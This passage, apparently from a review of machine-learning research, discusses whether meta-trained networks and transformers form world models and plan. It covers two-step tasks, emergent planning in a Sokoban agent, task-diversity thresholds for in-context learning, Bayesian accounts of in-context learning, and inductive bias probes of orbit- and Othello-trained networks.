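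The fits don't quite settle whether the networks plan, because they show more about how the networks update their beliefs about the rooms than about how they turn those beliefs into actions. A planner could infer which room gives high rewards in the same way as the latent-state agent and then work out the value of each button. Its choices would be nearly identical to those of an agent with a fixed rule.

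Activity in a related network also suggests that it tracks a latent state. Wang and colleagues trained the network on a task for monkeys in which either the left or the right target gave juice, with occasional reversals. At the start of each trial, the network's activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which target was currently rewarded, and it jumped to the other cluster after a reversal. When one target stopped giving juice, the network immediately predicted more reward from the other, before trying it. Tracking which target is currently rewarded is enough to explain this inference, even though it looks like reasoning.

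Another approach is to change the task so that simple reactions fail. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the buttons occasionally swap destinations, so a reward in the red room no longer indicates which button to press. A planner that tracks the transitions adjusts easily, but a latent-state agent has to combine two hidden facts: which room gives rewards and where each button leads. Akam and colleagues proposed this change because it makes the latent-state strategy much more complicated, though not impossible. With only four combinations, a network trained on all of them often enough could learn a reaction to each.

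The traditional test in animals avoids this problem by changing what the animal wants. A rat learns to press two levers, each of which gives pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness, away from the levers. When the rat can next press either lever, neither gives pellets. If the rat avoids the lever for the flavour it now dislikes, it must know which pellet each lever produces, because it has never pressed that lever and received a pellet it disliked. An equivalent test for a meta-trained agent would need a change of goal that its training hadn't covered, because otherwise the agent could have learned the right reaction in advance.

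*Been There, Done That* (2018) made the two-step task harder in a different way, by giving the agent a memory for individual episodes and showing barcodes in the second stage as cues to earlier experiences. The agent learned to combine recalled episodes with the structure of the task, which the paper calls episodic model-based control. Like people, it used this strategy alongside slower ones that average over many trials. A fixed rule could in principle explain this too, since an agent that recalls a reward in the red room needs only the rule that red means left.

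If every episode arranged many rooms and doors differently, a list of reactions would soon become too long to learn. *Learning to reinforcement learn* cites a 2007 study by Ilin and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a method that calculates the value of each location from the values of its neighbours. The paper interprets this as a sign that more diverse tasks can produce something closer to explicit planning, and predicts that many meta-trained agents will fall between the model-free and model-based extremes.

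### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network with model-free reinforcement learning on a range of problems that each had a causal structure. They report that the trained agent earned rewards in new situations by drawing causal conclusions from passive observations, choosing informative interventions, and making counterfactual predictions.

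These abilities require different knowledge. Suppose a plant's weekly growth in centimetres equals the litres of water it gets plus an amount that depends on the weather and averages 3. Someone who only watches a gardener may misjudge the effect of water, because the gardener may water more in dry weeks, when plants grow less. An experimenter who sets the water to 4 litres avoids this problem and can expect 7 centimetres of growth. Now suppose the plant got 2 litres last week and grew 7 centimetres, and the counterfactual question is how much it would have grown with 4 litres. The weather must have added 5 centimetres, so it would have grown 9. This differs from the experimenter's forecast because it uses last week's weather instead of the average.

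A transition function alone can't always answer counterfactual questions, as Nayebi's hidden-coin example showed. An agent that answers them correctly in new problems must therefore use information about the particular occasion as well as the general effect of its actions, which is more than the two-step task requires. Dasgupta and colleagues present the result as a sign that causal reasoning can arise without a built-in causal algorithm.

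Even so, right answers don't show that the agent imagines the alternative. In the example, it could add the extra 2 litres to last week's growth, a rule that works for every plant that follows this formula. It could also have learned from reward alone which interventions are worth making, like the agent in the second section's coin game. The case for a causal model gets stronger as the new problems differ more from those in training, because a shortcut would then have to cover more kinds of causal structure.

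### Adapting as fast as people

Much larger agents can learn new tasks at a human pace. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested AdA, a meta-trained agent from DeepMind, on 30 hand-designed tasks that it had not seen in training. Human players attempted the same tasks, and both they and AdA improved with more trials. AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks. On most tasks its score rose at least as steeply as the human score, especially over the first few trials.

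This result makes it harder to dismiss fast adaptation as a feature of toy problems with two buttons. AdA's score rises with practice, which shows that it keeps something useful from earlier attempts. But the same curve could come from an agent that forms a hypothesis and plans a test of it, or from one that has learned good reactions to a wide range of early results. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the actions AdA takes after a failure are the ones that best distinguish the remaining explanations. Even then, such actions would not establish planning, because they would resemble those of a Bayes-optimal agent, and VariBAD showed that a network can approach Bayes-optimal behaviour without planning when it acts.

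### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

Planning requires a model that can predict what will happen before the agent observes it. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, asked whether such a model could arise from reward alone. They noted that brains evolved because they helped animals survive, not because they were selected directly for accurate predictions.

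Their agents had two networks, a policy and an internal model. At each time step the policy received the real observation with probability $p$. Otherwise it received the output of the internal model, which took the previous observation and action as its input:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = M(o_t, a_t)$$

If the previous observation was the model's own output, errors could build up until the next real observation arrived. The policy received no signal indicating whether an observation was real or came from the model. Freeman and colleagues trained both networks together to maximise reward and never scored the model on whether its outputs matched the world. These agents weren't meta-trained for fast learning, so the pressure to form a model came from the missing observations.

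One task was to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and then balance it. The agents still managed this when they saw only 10% of the frames. With 5%, they succeeded about half the time. To find out what the internal model had learned, the experimenters used it as a simulator. They trained new policies entirely inside the model, then tried them on the real cart. Some swung the pole up and balanced it briefly before it fell.

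The simulator was inaccurate about balance. In one model, the pole came to rest at a slant, so a policy trained in it aimed for the wrong angle. Freeman and colleagues explain that swinging the pole up is hard and needs decent predictions, while keeping it upright needs only occasional observations of the real pole. The model learned the part that the agent's reward depended on. When the agent could see most frames, it had little need for the model, and the model never learned how the pole moved.

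In a second task, the agent walked around a grid collecting apples and avoiding fires. Predicting the next view correctly mostly means shifting the current one. If the agent moves right, everything in view moves one cell to the left, and only the new column on the right is uncertain. A typical model learned this shift only for moves down and to the right, which was enough for the agent to do well.

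The model's architecture also affected what it learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same small calculation at every point of the grid, had 1,201 adjustable parameters and often learned recognisable shifts. A fully connected network had 10,650 and could have represented the correct predictions more closely, but its outputs made no sense as pictures of the grid. Its agents still scored nearly as well, so an experimenter could not have told from the score alone which agents had a readable model. Freeman and colleagues compare those outputs to the hidden state of a recurrent network, which can be useful to a policy without looking like the world.

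The last task was a car-racing game with images as input and a new track each time. Agents could still drive when they missed 70% of the frames. Their models predicted upcoming bends and how the car would shift relative to the road after steering. After many steps without a real image, one model predicted a bend that wasn't there, until the next observation corrected it. The models also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view or they had predicted one.

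Freeman and colleagues also show that a controller can work well even when it is based on a badly wrong model, so success with a model is weak evidence that the model is accurate. For the simpler problem of keeping an already upright pole balanced, they chose the numbers describing the pole's motion at random and calculated a controller from them. Controllers calculated from a wide range of wrong numbers still stabilised the real pole.

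The result shows that training for reward, without any training on prediction, can produce a model whose predictions depend on the agent's actions. But the policy used these predictions only to replace missing observations. After the agent chose an action, the model predicted the next observation, and the policy responded to that prediction. The policy never compared the predicted results of different actions, so these agents had part of what planning requires but didn't plan.

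### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Some model-free agents seem to look ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. This makes Sokoban a natural test of planning, and Kirsh expected agents that only react to present cues to fail in worlds with traps like these.

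Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple decoders, to read concepts relevant to a plan from the network's activity. They then followed how plans formed in that activity. Finally, they intervened on those plans and confirmed that this affected what the agent did. The interventions matter because a probe alone could pick up information that the network never uses, as the untrained networks in the previous section showed. Bush and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence from a network's internal workings that model-free agents can learn to plan.

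Two further findings fit this reading. The plans appeared in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before it acted. Extra time helps an agent that is still working out what to do much more than one that retrieves a ready-made response. The plans also developed in a way that strongly resembled a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forward from the starting position and backward from the goal until the two meet.

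The same kind of experiment could help determine whether a network trained on the two-step task is a planner or a latent-state agent. Before a planner presses a button, its activity should contain a prediction of which room each button leads to, and changing one of those predictions should change its choice. A latent-state agent has an estimate of which room gives the reward, but no prediction of where each button leads.

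DRC shows that training on reward can produce planning, but not that pressure to learn quickly does. Sokoban's rules never change, and the player can see the whole board. DRC could therefore learn how boxes move over a long training run and store that knowledge in its weights, and it had no hidden map to discover. An agent in one of Duan's mazes would have to work out the map from a few dozen steps of experience before it could search for a route.

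## How the variety of training environments decides what is learned

A network trained on many environments can adapt to its current one in two ways. It can identify the environment as one from training and use the information about it stored in its weights, or it can infer how the environment works from its context (all the input it has received so far). Both look like fast learning, but only the second works in an environment unlike any in training.

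### Recognising a coin or counting its tosses

If training uses only the 0.8 and 0.2 coins from the two-coin game, the best predictor infers which coin is being tossed. If training covers every possible bias equally, the best predictor counts heads and tails instead. The table shows each method's average extra loss over 100 tosses, in bits, compared with a predictor given the coin's bias.

| Method | Either training coin | New coin, 60% heads |
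|---|---|---|
| Recognise one of the two coins | 1.0 | 16 |
| Count heads and tails | 2.6 | 2.3 |

With two training coins, recognition saves 1.6 bits per sequence, and the training loss doesn't register its failure on the 60% coin.

Now suppose the trainer uses 1,000 coins with biases picked at random between 0 and 1. An ideal recogniser weighs all 1,000 candidates and makes almost the same predictions as the counting rule. It saves only about 0.006 bits per sequence, but has to store 1,000 biases that the counting rule doesn't need. A network that learns the counting rule therefore does almost as well in training and can also handle coins it wasn't trained on.

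Both methods are Bayesian mixtures. The recogniser's prior covers only the training coins, and the counter's prior covers every coin.

### In-context learning as recognition

An early theory held that language models learn in context by recognizing what kind of document they are processing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Its training data included many short biographies, which typically go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict how a document continues, the model has to infer what kind of document it is, and it can make the same inference from the examples in the prompt.

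In the formal version, every document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a word from each. The difficulty is that prompts don't look like documents, since no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". After $n$ examples, the posterior weight of a concept $\theta$ relative to the right one, $\theta^*$, is

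$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\, e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$$

where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If it settles at a negative value for every wrong concept, only the right one survives. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when each example carries more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples destroy. Longer examples help because every word can add evidence.

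The proof assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in training, so it explains how a model could pick out a known task but not how it could learn a new one. On a small artificial dataset built this way, transformers and LSTMs learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Larger networks were also more accurate than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

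### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a transformer could solve tasks it had not been trained on. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. The network saw up to 16 examples of inputs $\mathbf{x}$ with targets $y = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$, and had to predict each target from its input and the earlier examples. The experimenters drew $M$ tasks from a Gaussian distribution, trained the network on those alone, and tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

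Ideal answers exist for both strategies. A recogniser averages the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A learner that allows for every possible task uses ridge regression, whose formula doesn't contain the training tasks at all:

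$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \left(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$$

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recogniser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and it reached it with far fewer tasks than the recogniser needed. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more sequences from each task. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, this encouraged memorising. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and the extra sequences brought the network closer to ridge regression.

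Above the threshold, the transformer no longer minimises its training loss. The proof in the second section shows that the Bayesian mixture over the training tasks, here the recogniser, gets the best possible score. The transformer scores slightly worse than that on its training tasks and much better on new ones. Lack of exposure does not obviously explain this, since with 32,768 tasks the standard run still included about 3,900 sequences from each. The experimenters also built a recogniser with deliberately blurred tasks and chose the blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so it did not just have a blurred memory of its training tasks.

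The threshold depended on the network and the problem. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy to some extent. In small networks, adding layers or width raised the threshold, as expected if capacity makes memorising easier. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

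"Non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian relative to the specific tasks used in training. Ridge regression is the Bayesian solution for a Gaussian prior, so above the threshold the network still behaves as if it had a model, but one of the wider family from which its training tasks were drawn.

### The trade-off between fit and complexity

Why would a network learn the general method when memorising scores better? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer that a network weighs how well a strategy fits against how complicated it is. They trained transformers on regression, on classification, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn, which is the coin problem with more than two outcomes. In all three, the networks' behaviour lay mostly between a memorising predictor $M$, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalising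 predictor $G$, which knows the distribution they came from. Wurgaft and colleagues model it as a weighted average:

$$\text{prediction} = P(M)\,M + P(G)\,G$$

Each strategy's weight is a probability that changes over training. Lower loss raises it, and greater complexity lowers it. With three adjustable numbers, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without access to the networks' own parameters.

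As a rough calculation, suppose storing one coin's bias carries the same penalty for the network as 10 bits of loss. Recognizing that coin then becomes worthwhile once it reduces the total loss by more than 10 bits.

| Training coins | Bits saved per sequence | Cost of storage in bits | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.8 and 0.2) | 1.6 | 20 | 13 |
| 100 at random | 0.057 | 1,000 | 17,500 |
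| 1,000 at random | 0.0057 | 10,000 | 1.75 million |

Between the last two rows, the number of coins rises tenfold and the number of sequences required rises a hundredfold, because each added coin increases the storage and reduces the saving. In their experiments too, the time before a network switched from generalising to memorising grew faster than the number of tasks.

This explains why the ability to handle new tasks can appear during training and then fade. The network favours the simple strategy while data are scarce and the better-fitting one later. This also raises a doubt about the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, since a network above it might still start memorising after a long enough run. They tested this by training small networks four times as long, for two million steps, and the networks did not start memorising. This is evidence that the threshold isn't simply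 a result of short training, but it can't rule out a switch much later.

The two strategies may cooperate as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a transformer could solve either from its weights or from its context. In-context learning appeared and then faded, but the network ended up combining both strategies. In-context learning may have emerged only because the two strategies cooperated.

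### Whether language models update like Bayesians

All of these accounts treat in-context learning as some form of Bayesian inference, and that is open to a direct test. When the order of observations carries no information, as with tosses of a single coin, a Bayesian predictor can't expect its own next prediction to be higher or lower than its present one. In the two-coin game, the prediction after one head is 0.68. Another head raises it to 0.765 and a tail lowers it to 0.5, so the average next prediction is

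$$0.68 \times 0.765 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. A predictor whose estimates tend to drift upwards, whatever the coin does, lacks it.

Falck and colleagues (2024) reported that large language models violate the property and concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models as a source of expert knowledge, cites both this result and a contrary one from Dalal and Misra (2024), who propose a framework in which in-context learning is consistent with Bayesian learning.

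The theory of Xie and colleagues suggests one defence of the Bayesian account. The property, in this form, holds only for a predictor that assumes order is uninformative. Language models train on text, where order matters a great deal, and in Xie's model the examples in a prompt depend on one another under the training distribution. An exact Bayesian predictor for that distribution could therefore violate the property when it reads a list of coin tosses. But if an unknown prior can excuse any violation, knowing that a language model is Bayesian is little help in predicting its output. The regression experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters chose the prior and could calculate the right answer.

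### Two ways to adapt a world model

A regression task has a hidden rule, but nothing in it responds to actions. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to networks that predict what an agent will observe after each action. They call the two modes environment recognition and environment learning. In environment recognition, the weights hold a separate model of each training environment, and the network uses the context only to select one. In environment learning, the network works out what each action does from evidence in its context, and needs no stored copy of the environment.

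They derive an upper limit on the prediction error of each mode after a context of $T$ steps. The error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the predicted and the true distribution give to any event. For recognition it is at most

$$\min\left[\frac{\alpha\,(N-1)}{3\sqrt{T}},\; D\right] + B$$

where $N$ is the number of training environments, $D$ is the largest difference between any two of them, and $\alpha$ measures how unevenly such differences are spread over situations. $B$ is the best-matching error, meaning the error that remains when the network uses the closest environment it knows. For learning, the limit is

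$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\log(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the context is long enough. Here $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions.

In a new environment, a longer context can't reduce $B$, so a recogniser's error may never approach zero. On the training environments, $B$ is close to zero, and the comparison depends on the other terms. For environments with five visible states and two actions, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 2$, the limit for learning is about $24.5/\sqrt{T}$. If the environments differ enough for $D$ not to matter, recognition has the lower limit with up to 37 training environments, and learning has the lower limit with more than 37. This threshold is higher for more complicated environments.

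These are upper limits on the errors, and the one for recognition is loose. In the proof, the chance of confusing two given environments falls exponentially as the context grows. The limit falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{T}$, only because the proof assumes the worst pair of environments for each context length. Wang and colleagues use the comparison to predict when each mode should emerge, but this prediction has to be tested by experiment.

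### Cart-poles with different physics

The first experiments used a cart that balances a hinged pole. The experimenters created different versions by varying gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length. They trained five models: one each on 1, 4 and 16 versions, and two on 8,000 versions. One set of 8,000 covered only a narrow range of physics, close to the standard cart-pole, and the other covered a wide range. Each model trained on 25.6 million time steps.

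The model trained on one version of the environment didn't improve with context. The model trained on four did well on those four and much worse on others, as expected of a model that recognises environments it has already seen. Training on sixteen versions from the wide range gave about the same results as training on 8,000 from the narrow range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range gave clearly better results than either. Variety therefore depends on how different the environments are as well as how many there are. The model with the widest training started slowly and needed more than ten steps of context to overtake the model trained on four versions.

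The experimenters also tested whether the models did more than pick the closest match. For 130 new cart-poles, they applied the true physics of every training version and took the smallest error as the best-matching error. A recogniser shouldn't beat this by much after a long context, when it has settled on one candidate. After more than 100 steps, the four-version model's largest errors were close to the best-matching error. As the number of training versions grew, the models' errors fell below it, so these models had picked up something about the new cart-pole that no stored version contained.

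As expected from the trade-off between fit and complexity, long training made the four-version model more accurate than an early copy on the cart-poles it was trained on, but considerably less accurate on new ones.

### Mazes and the length of the context

Duan's agent improved with practice even in new mazes, so it can't have relied on recognising whole layouts. But small mazes take little memory to solve. Wang and colleagues used large indoor mazes with random walls, textures, room sizes and camera angles, and gave the network only images of them. Their model compresses each image into a short code and uses a fixed-size memory to predict the next code from the codes and actions so far.

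They compared training on 128 mazes with training on 32,000, and recordings of 100 steps with recordings of 10,000. The total was 320 million frames in every case. The table gives the accuracy of next-image prediction in decibels. An increase of 3 decibels roughly halves the squared error.

| Training data | Known mazes, 10,000 steps of context | New mazes, 1 step | New mazes, 100 steps | New mazes, 10,000 steps |
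|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, short recordings | 21.8 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 26.0 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 20.5 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 20.3 |
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 25.1 | 16.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 |

With long recordings, the model trained on 128 mazes did better in its training mazes than the model trained on 32,000, but its squared error in new mazes was about twice as large. Variety was not enough without long recordings. With 32,000 mazes, the model trained on short recordings improved by less than 2 decibels over 10,000 steps of context, while the one trained on long recordings improved by more than 8. The latter was also the least accurate of the four models at the start, since a network trained to learn from its context has little information after one step.

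The architecture also mattered. After the same long, varied training, an LSTM-based comparison model reached 22.1 decibels in new mazes, while another comparison model, limited to the last four frames, reached 17.9.

Varied training helped less with predictions further ahead, which a planner would need. When the models predicted eight steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, the 32,000-maze model's lead over the 128-maze model fell from 3.3 decibels to 1.1.

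Some of what the varied model learned carried over to realistic simulated houses. After further training on 5,000 recordings from these houses, it reached 21.9 decibels with 1,000 steps of context, compared with 20.9 for the model first trained on 128 mazes and 19.7 for one without maze training. The varied model's performance also dropped more when the experimenters shuffled some of the images in its context, which is consistent with it relying more on the context and less on its weights.

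### What the networks hold inside

The experimenters trained these networks to predict the results of actions, so an observer can get a model of the maze from their predictions. It is harder to establish whether the networks' memory contains anything like a map. Wang and colleagues recorded the memory states during three walks through each of four new mazes, which differed only in the arrangement of their walls, and plotted the states in two dimensions. They measured how well the walks grouped by maze, and took the plots as a sign that learning to predict can produce a spatial map without a separate mapping module.

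The evidence is weaker than that. Groups of this kind show that the memory distinguishes one maze from another, but a label for each maze could produce the same groups as a map. Even an untrained network might separate the mazes to some extent, because they supply different images. A better test would try to read the position of a particular wall from the memory, and compare the result with an untrained network's.

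The internal evidence is more exact in simpler settings. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai et al., 2024) studied transformers trained to predict sequences from small hidden Markov models. An ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state can be plotted as points, which form a fractal for some of these processes. A linear readout of the transformer's activity reproduced the pattern. It also distinguished beliefs that imply the same next symbol but different later ones, so the activity held more information than predicting the next symbol required. This stored information counts as a model in the third sense. But each transformer learned a single process, so it tracked the present state of a familiar environment rather than the identity of an unfamiliar one.

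### Adapting the weights instead of the context

A world model can also adapt by changing its weights. Gradient steps are slow and can overfit when data are scarce. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace them with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. Their method, CLAW, takes three episodes of random actions in the present environment, lasting between 7.5 and 75 seconds, and produces a small correction for each layer of the world model:

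$$W = W_0 + AB$$

The original weights $W_0$ stay fixed. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are narrow, so a rank-16 correction to a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs takes 16,384 numbers instead of 262,144. The agent then plans with the corrected model by simulating candidate actions a few steps ahead. This is planning in the fifth sense, but the designers built it in.

On simulated robots that differed in strength, goal or running direction, CLAW performed nearly as well as an agent that received the true difference as an input. Gradient-based adaptation to the same small dataset got worse with many steps. Even the agent that received the true difference got worse when it took gradient steps, because it had only noise left to fit.

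To compare CLAW with in-context adaptation, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil gave fixed world models the same summary of the context. Some models received the summary as an extra input, and others used it to rescale and shift their internal activity. The task was to make a robot with one of two bodies run forward. At a medium model size, the average return was 556 with the summary as an input and 714 with rescaling. CLAW reached 817 with corrections of rank 8 and 917 with rank 32. It needed nearly four times as many generated numbers as rescaling to reach the same return. The methods did not clearly differ for the smallest and largest models, and the largest could represent both bodies without the context.

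This compares ways of using recognition. The families contained between 2 and 20 environments, and CLAW learns to produce corrections only for environments it was trained on. Its summary also averages over all observed transitions and loses their order, whereas the maze models kept adding to their memory for thousands of steps. The results therefore don't show that adapting weights is better than adapting in context in new environments, and Palafox and Fridovich-Keil leave better generalisation to future work.

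## Testing for a world model by how fast a system learns something new

If a model of the environment speeds up learning, the way a system learns from a few examples should reveal which model it has. Several research groups use this inference to study networks whose memory is hard to interpret. They teach a system something new, then look at what it infers or measure how much experience it needs.

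### From learning back to a model

Suppose two agents have explored an open hall, where going north and then east leads to the same spot as going east and then north. A researcher tells them that the first route ends on a red tile, then asks about the second. An agent with a map should answer "red" at once, but one that has memorised the routes as separate lists of moves has no reason to connect them. If both agents were equally good at predicting where they would meet a wall, as they may have been, the difference would appear only when they had to learn something new.

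Fast learning is weak evidence of a world model if a system without one could learn just as fast. Suppose a system with a model would master a new game quickly 90% of the time, and a system without one 60% of the time. Quick success then raises the probability that the system has a model from 50% to only 60%. If researchers can design the game so that systems without a model master it quickly only 10% of the time, the same result raises the probability to 90%.

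A system can learn fast without forming a good model of the new environment. It may have trained on a nearly identical task and only need to recognise it. It may explore well and find useful evidence sooner, without learning more from each observation. It may write a program that does the modelling for it, or, if the test counts only actions, do a lot of computation between them. Slow learning doesn't rule out a good model either, since a system that has one may still explore or plan badly.

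### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea behind the two routes into a general test. A foundation model is a network that people train on a large body of data and then adapt to other tasks. Its inductive bias is its tendency to favour some kinds of function over others when several fit the data. Every learner has such a bias, because no learner does better than any other on average across all possible functions. If a network has learned a particular world model, it should favour functions that depend only on the state of that world.

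In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues had studied networks trained on taxi routes, among other data, by examining their outputs on the task they had trained for. The newer test examines how a network adapts to other tasks. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a candidate world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule $\phi$ that assigns every input $x$ to a state. In the hall, an input is a list of moves and the state is the spot where they end.
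2. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and use these labels to build a dataset of 100 examples. Inputs that lead to the same state always get the same label.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it a little further, and record its predictions $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for other inputs.
4. They repeat this with 100 datasets, each time starting from a fresh copy of the original network.
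5. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the datasets.

Two measures summarise the comparison:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\left(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\left(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\right)$$

R-IB is high if the network gives the same label to inputs in the same state, such as two routes to the same spot. D-IB is high if its labels for different states vary independently. A network that always predicted the label 1 would have a perfect R-IB but fail on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

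Decoding a state from a network's activity shows that the network stores the information, which is the third of the five senses of having a model. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on that state when it learns, and a network could store the state without doing so. Researchers have to supply the candidate world model, so failing the probe doesn't reveal what the network has learned instead.

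### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits had also learned Newtonian mechanics. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from geometric patterns, such as the ellipse each planet follows around the sun. Newton's laws later explained these patterns and applied to many other problems.

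They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. The network therefore had to infer each system's properties from the earlier part of the sequence, as a memory-based meta-learner does. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in new systems. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

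In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. For continuous states like these, they compared the network's predictions with those of a learner that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

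They then had it learn the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Given the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated pairs of a planet and a sun. They then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples of new systems. The search returned five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. For a simple method that received the true state and used the two most similar labelled cases, the search returned Newton's formula every time.

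A network that predicts positions may not need some of this information. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the path gives almost no evidence of that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this difficulty by giving the network two labelled forces from every test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions implied a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$. The difficulty of inferring mass therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. But the failure shows only that the network didn't build on the Newtonian state when it learned a new task. Its activity may still have contained much of that state.

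A smaller trial used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 observations from each of five solar systems. For ten of them, the models also received the size of the force, with no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so a system that has read about a law won't necessarily use it to interpret unfamiliar data.

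### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two simpler worlds. In one, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. The other is the board game Othello, where the network receives only the list of moves and the state is the arrangement of pieces. They trained five types of network to predict the next move, and almost all the networks' top predictions were legal. The table shows the results for two types, with untrained networks for comparison.

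| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training clearly helped the LSTM on the line. On Othello, training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so the trained transformer confused different boards more often than an untrained one did.

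The transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for pairs that allowed different next moves. All five types of network showed a gap in the same direction. They seem to group boards partly by their legal next moves, the information their training tested most directly. An ideal predictor of whole games would have to distinguish boards with the same legal next moves, because they usually allow different moves later.

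The random labels make this a severe test. A learner that tracked the whole board but tended to give similar boards similar labels would often give different boards the same label, which would lower its D-IB. The scores also depend on the amount of data. The transformer's D-IB was 0.85 with 500 examples per dataset, but 0.36 with 10.

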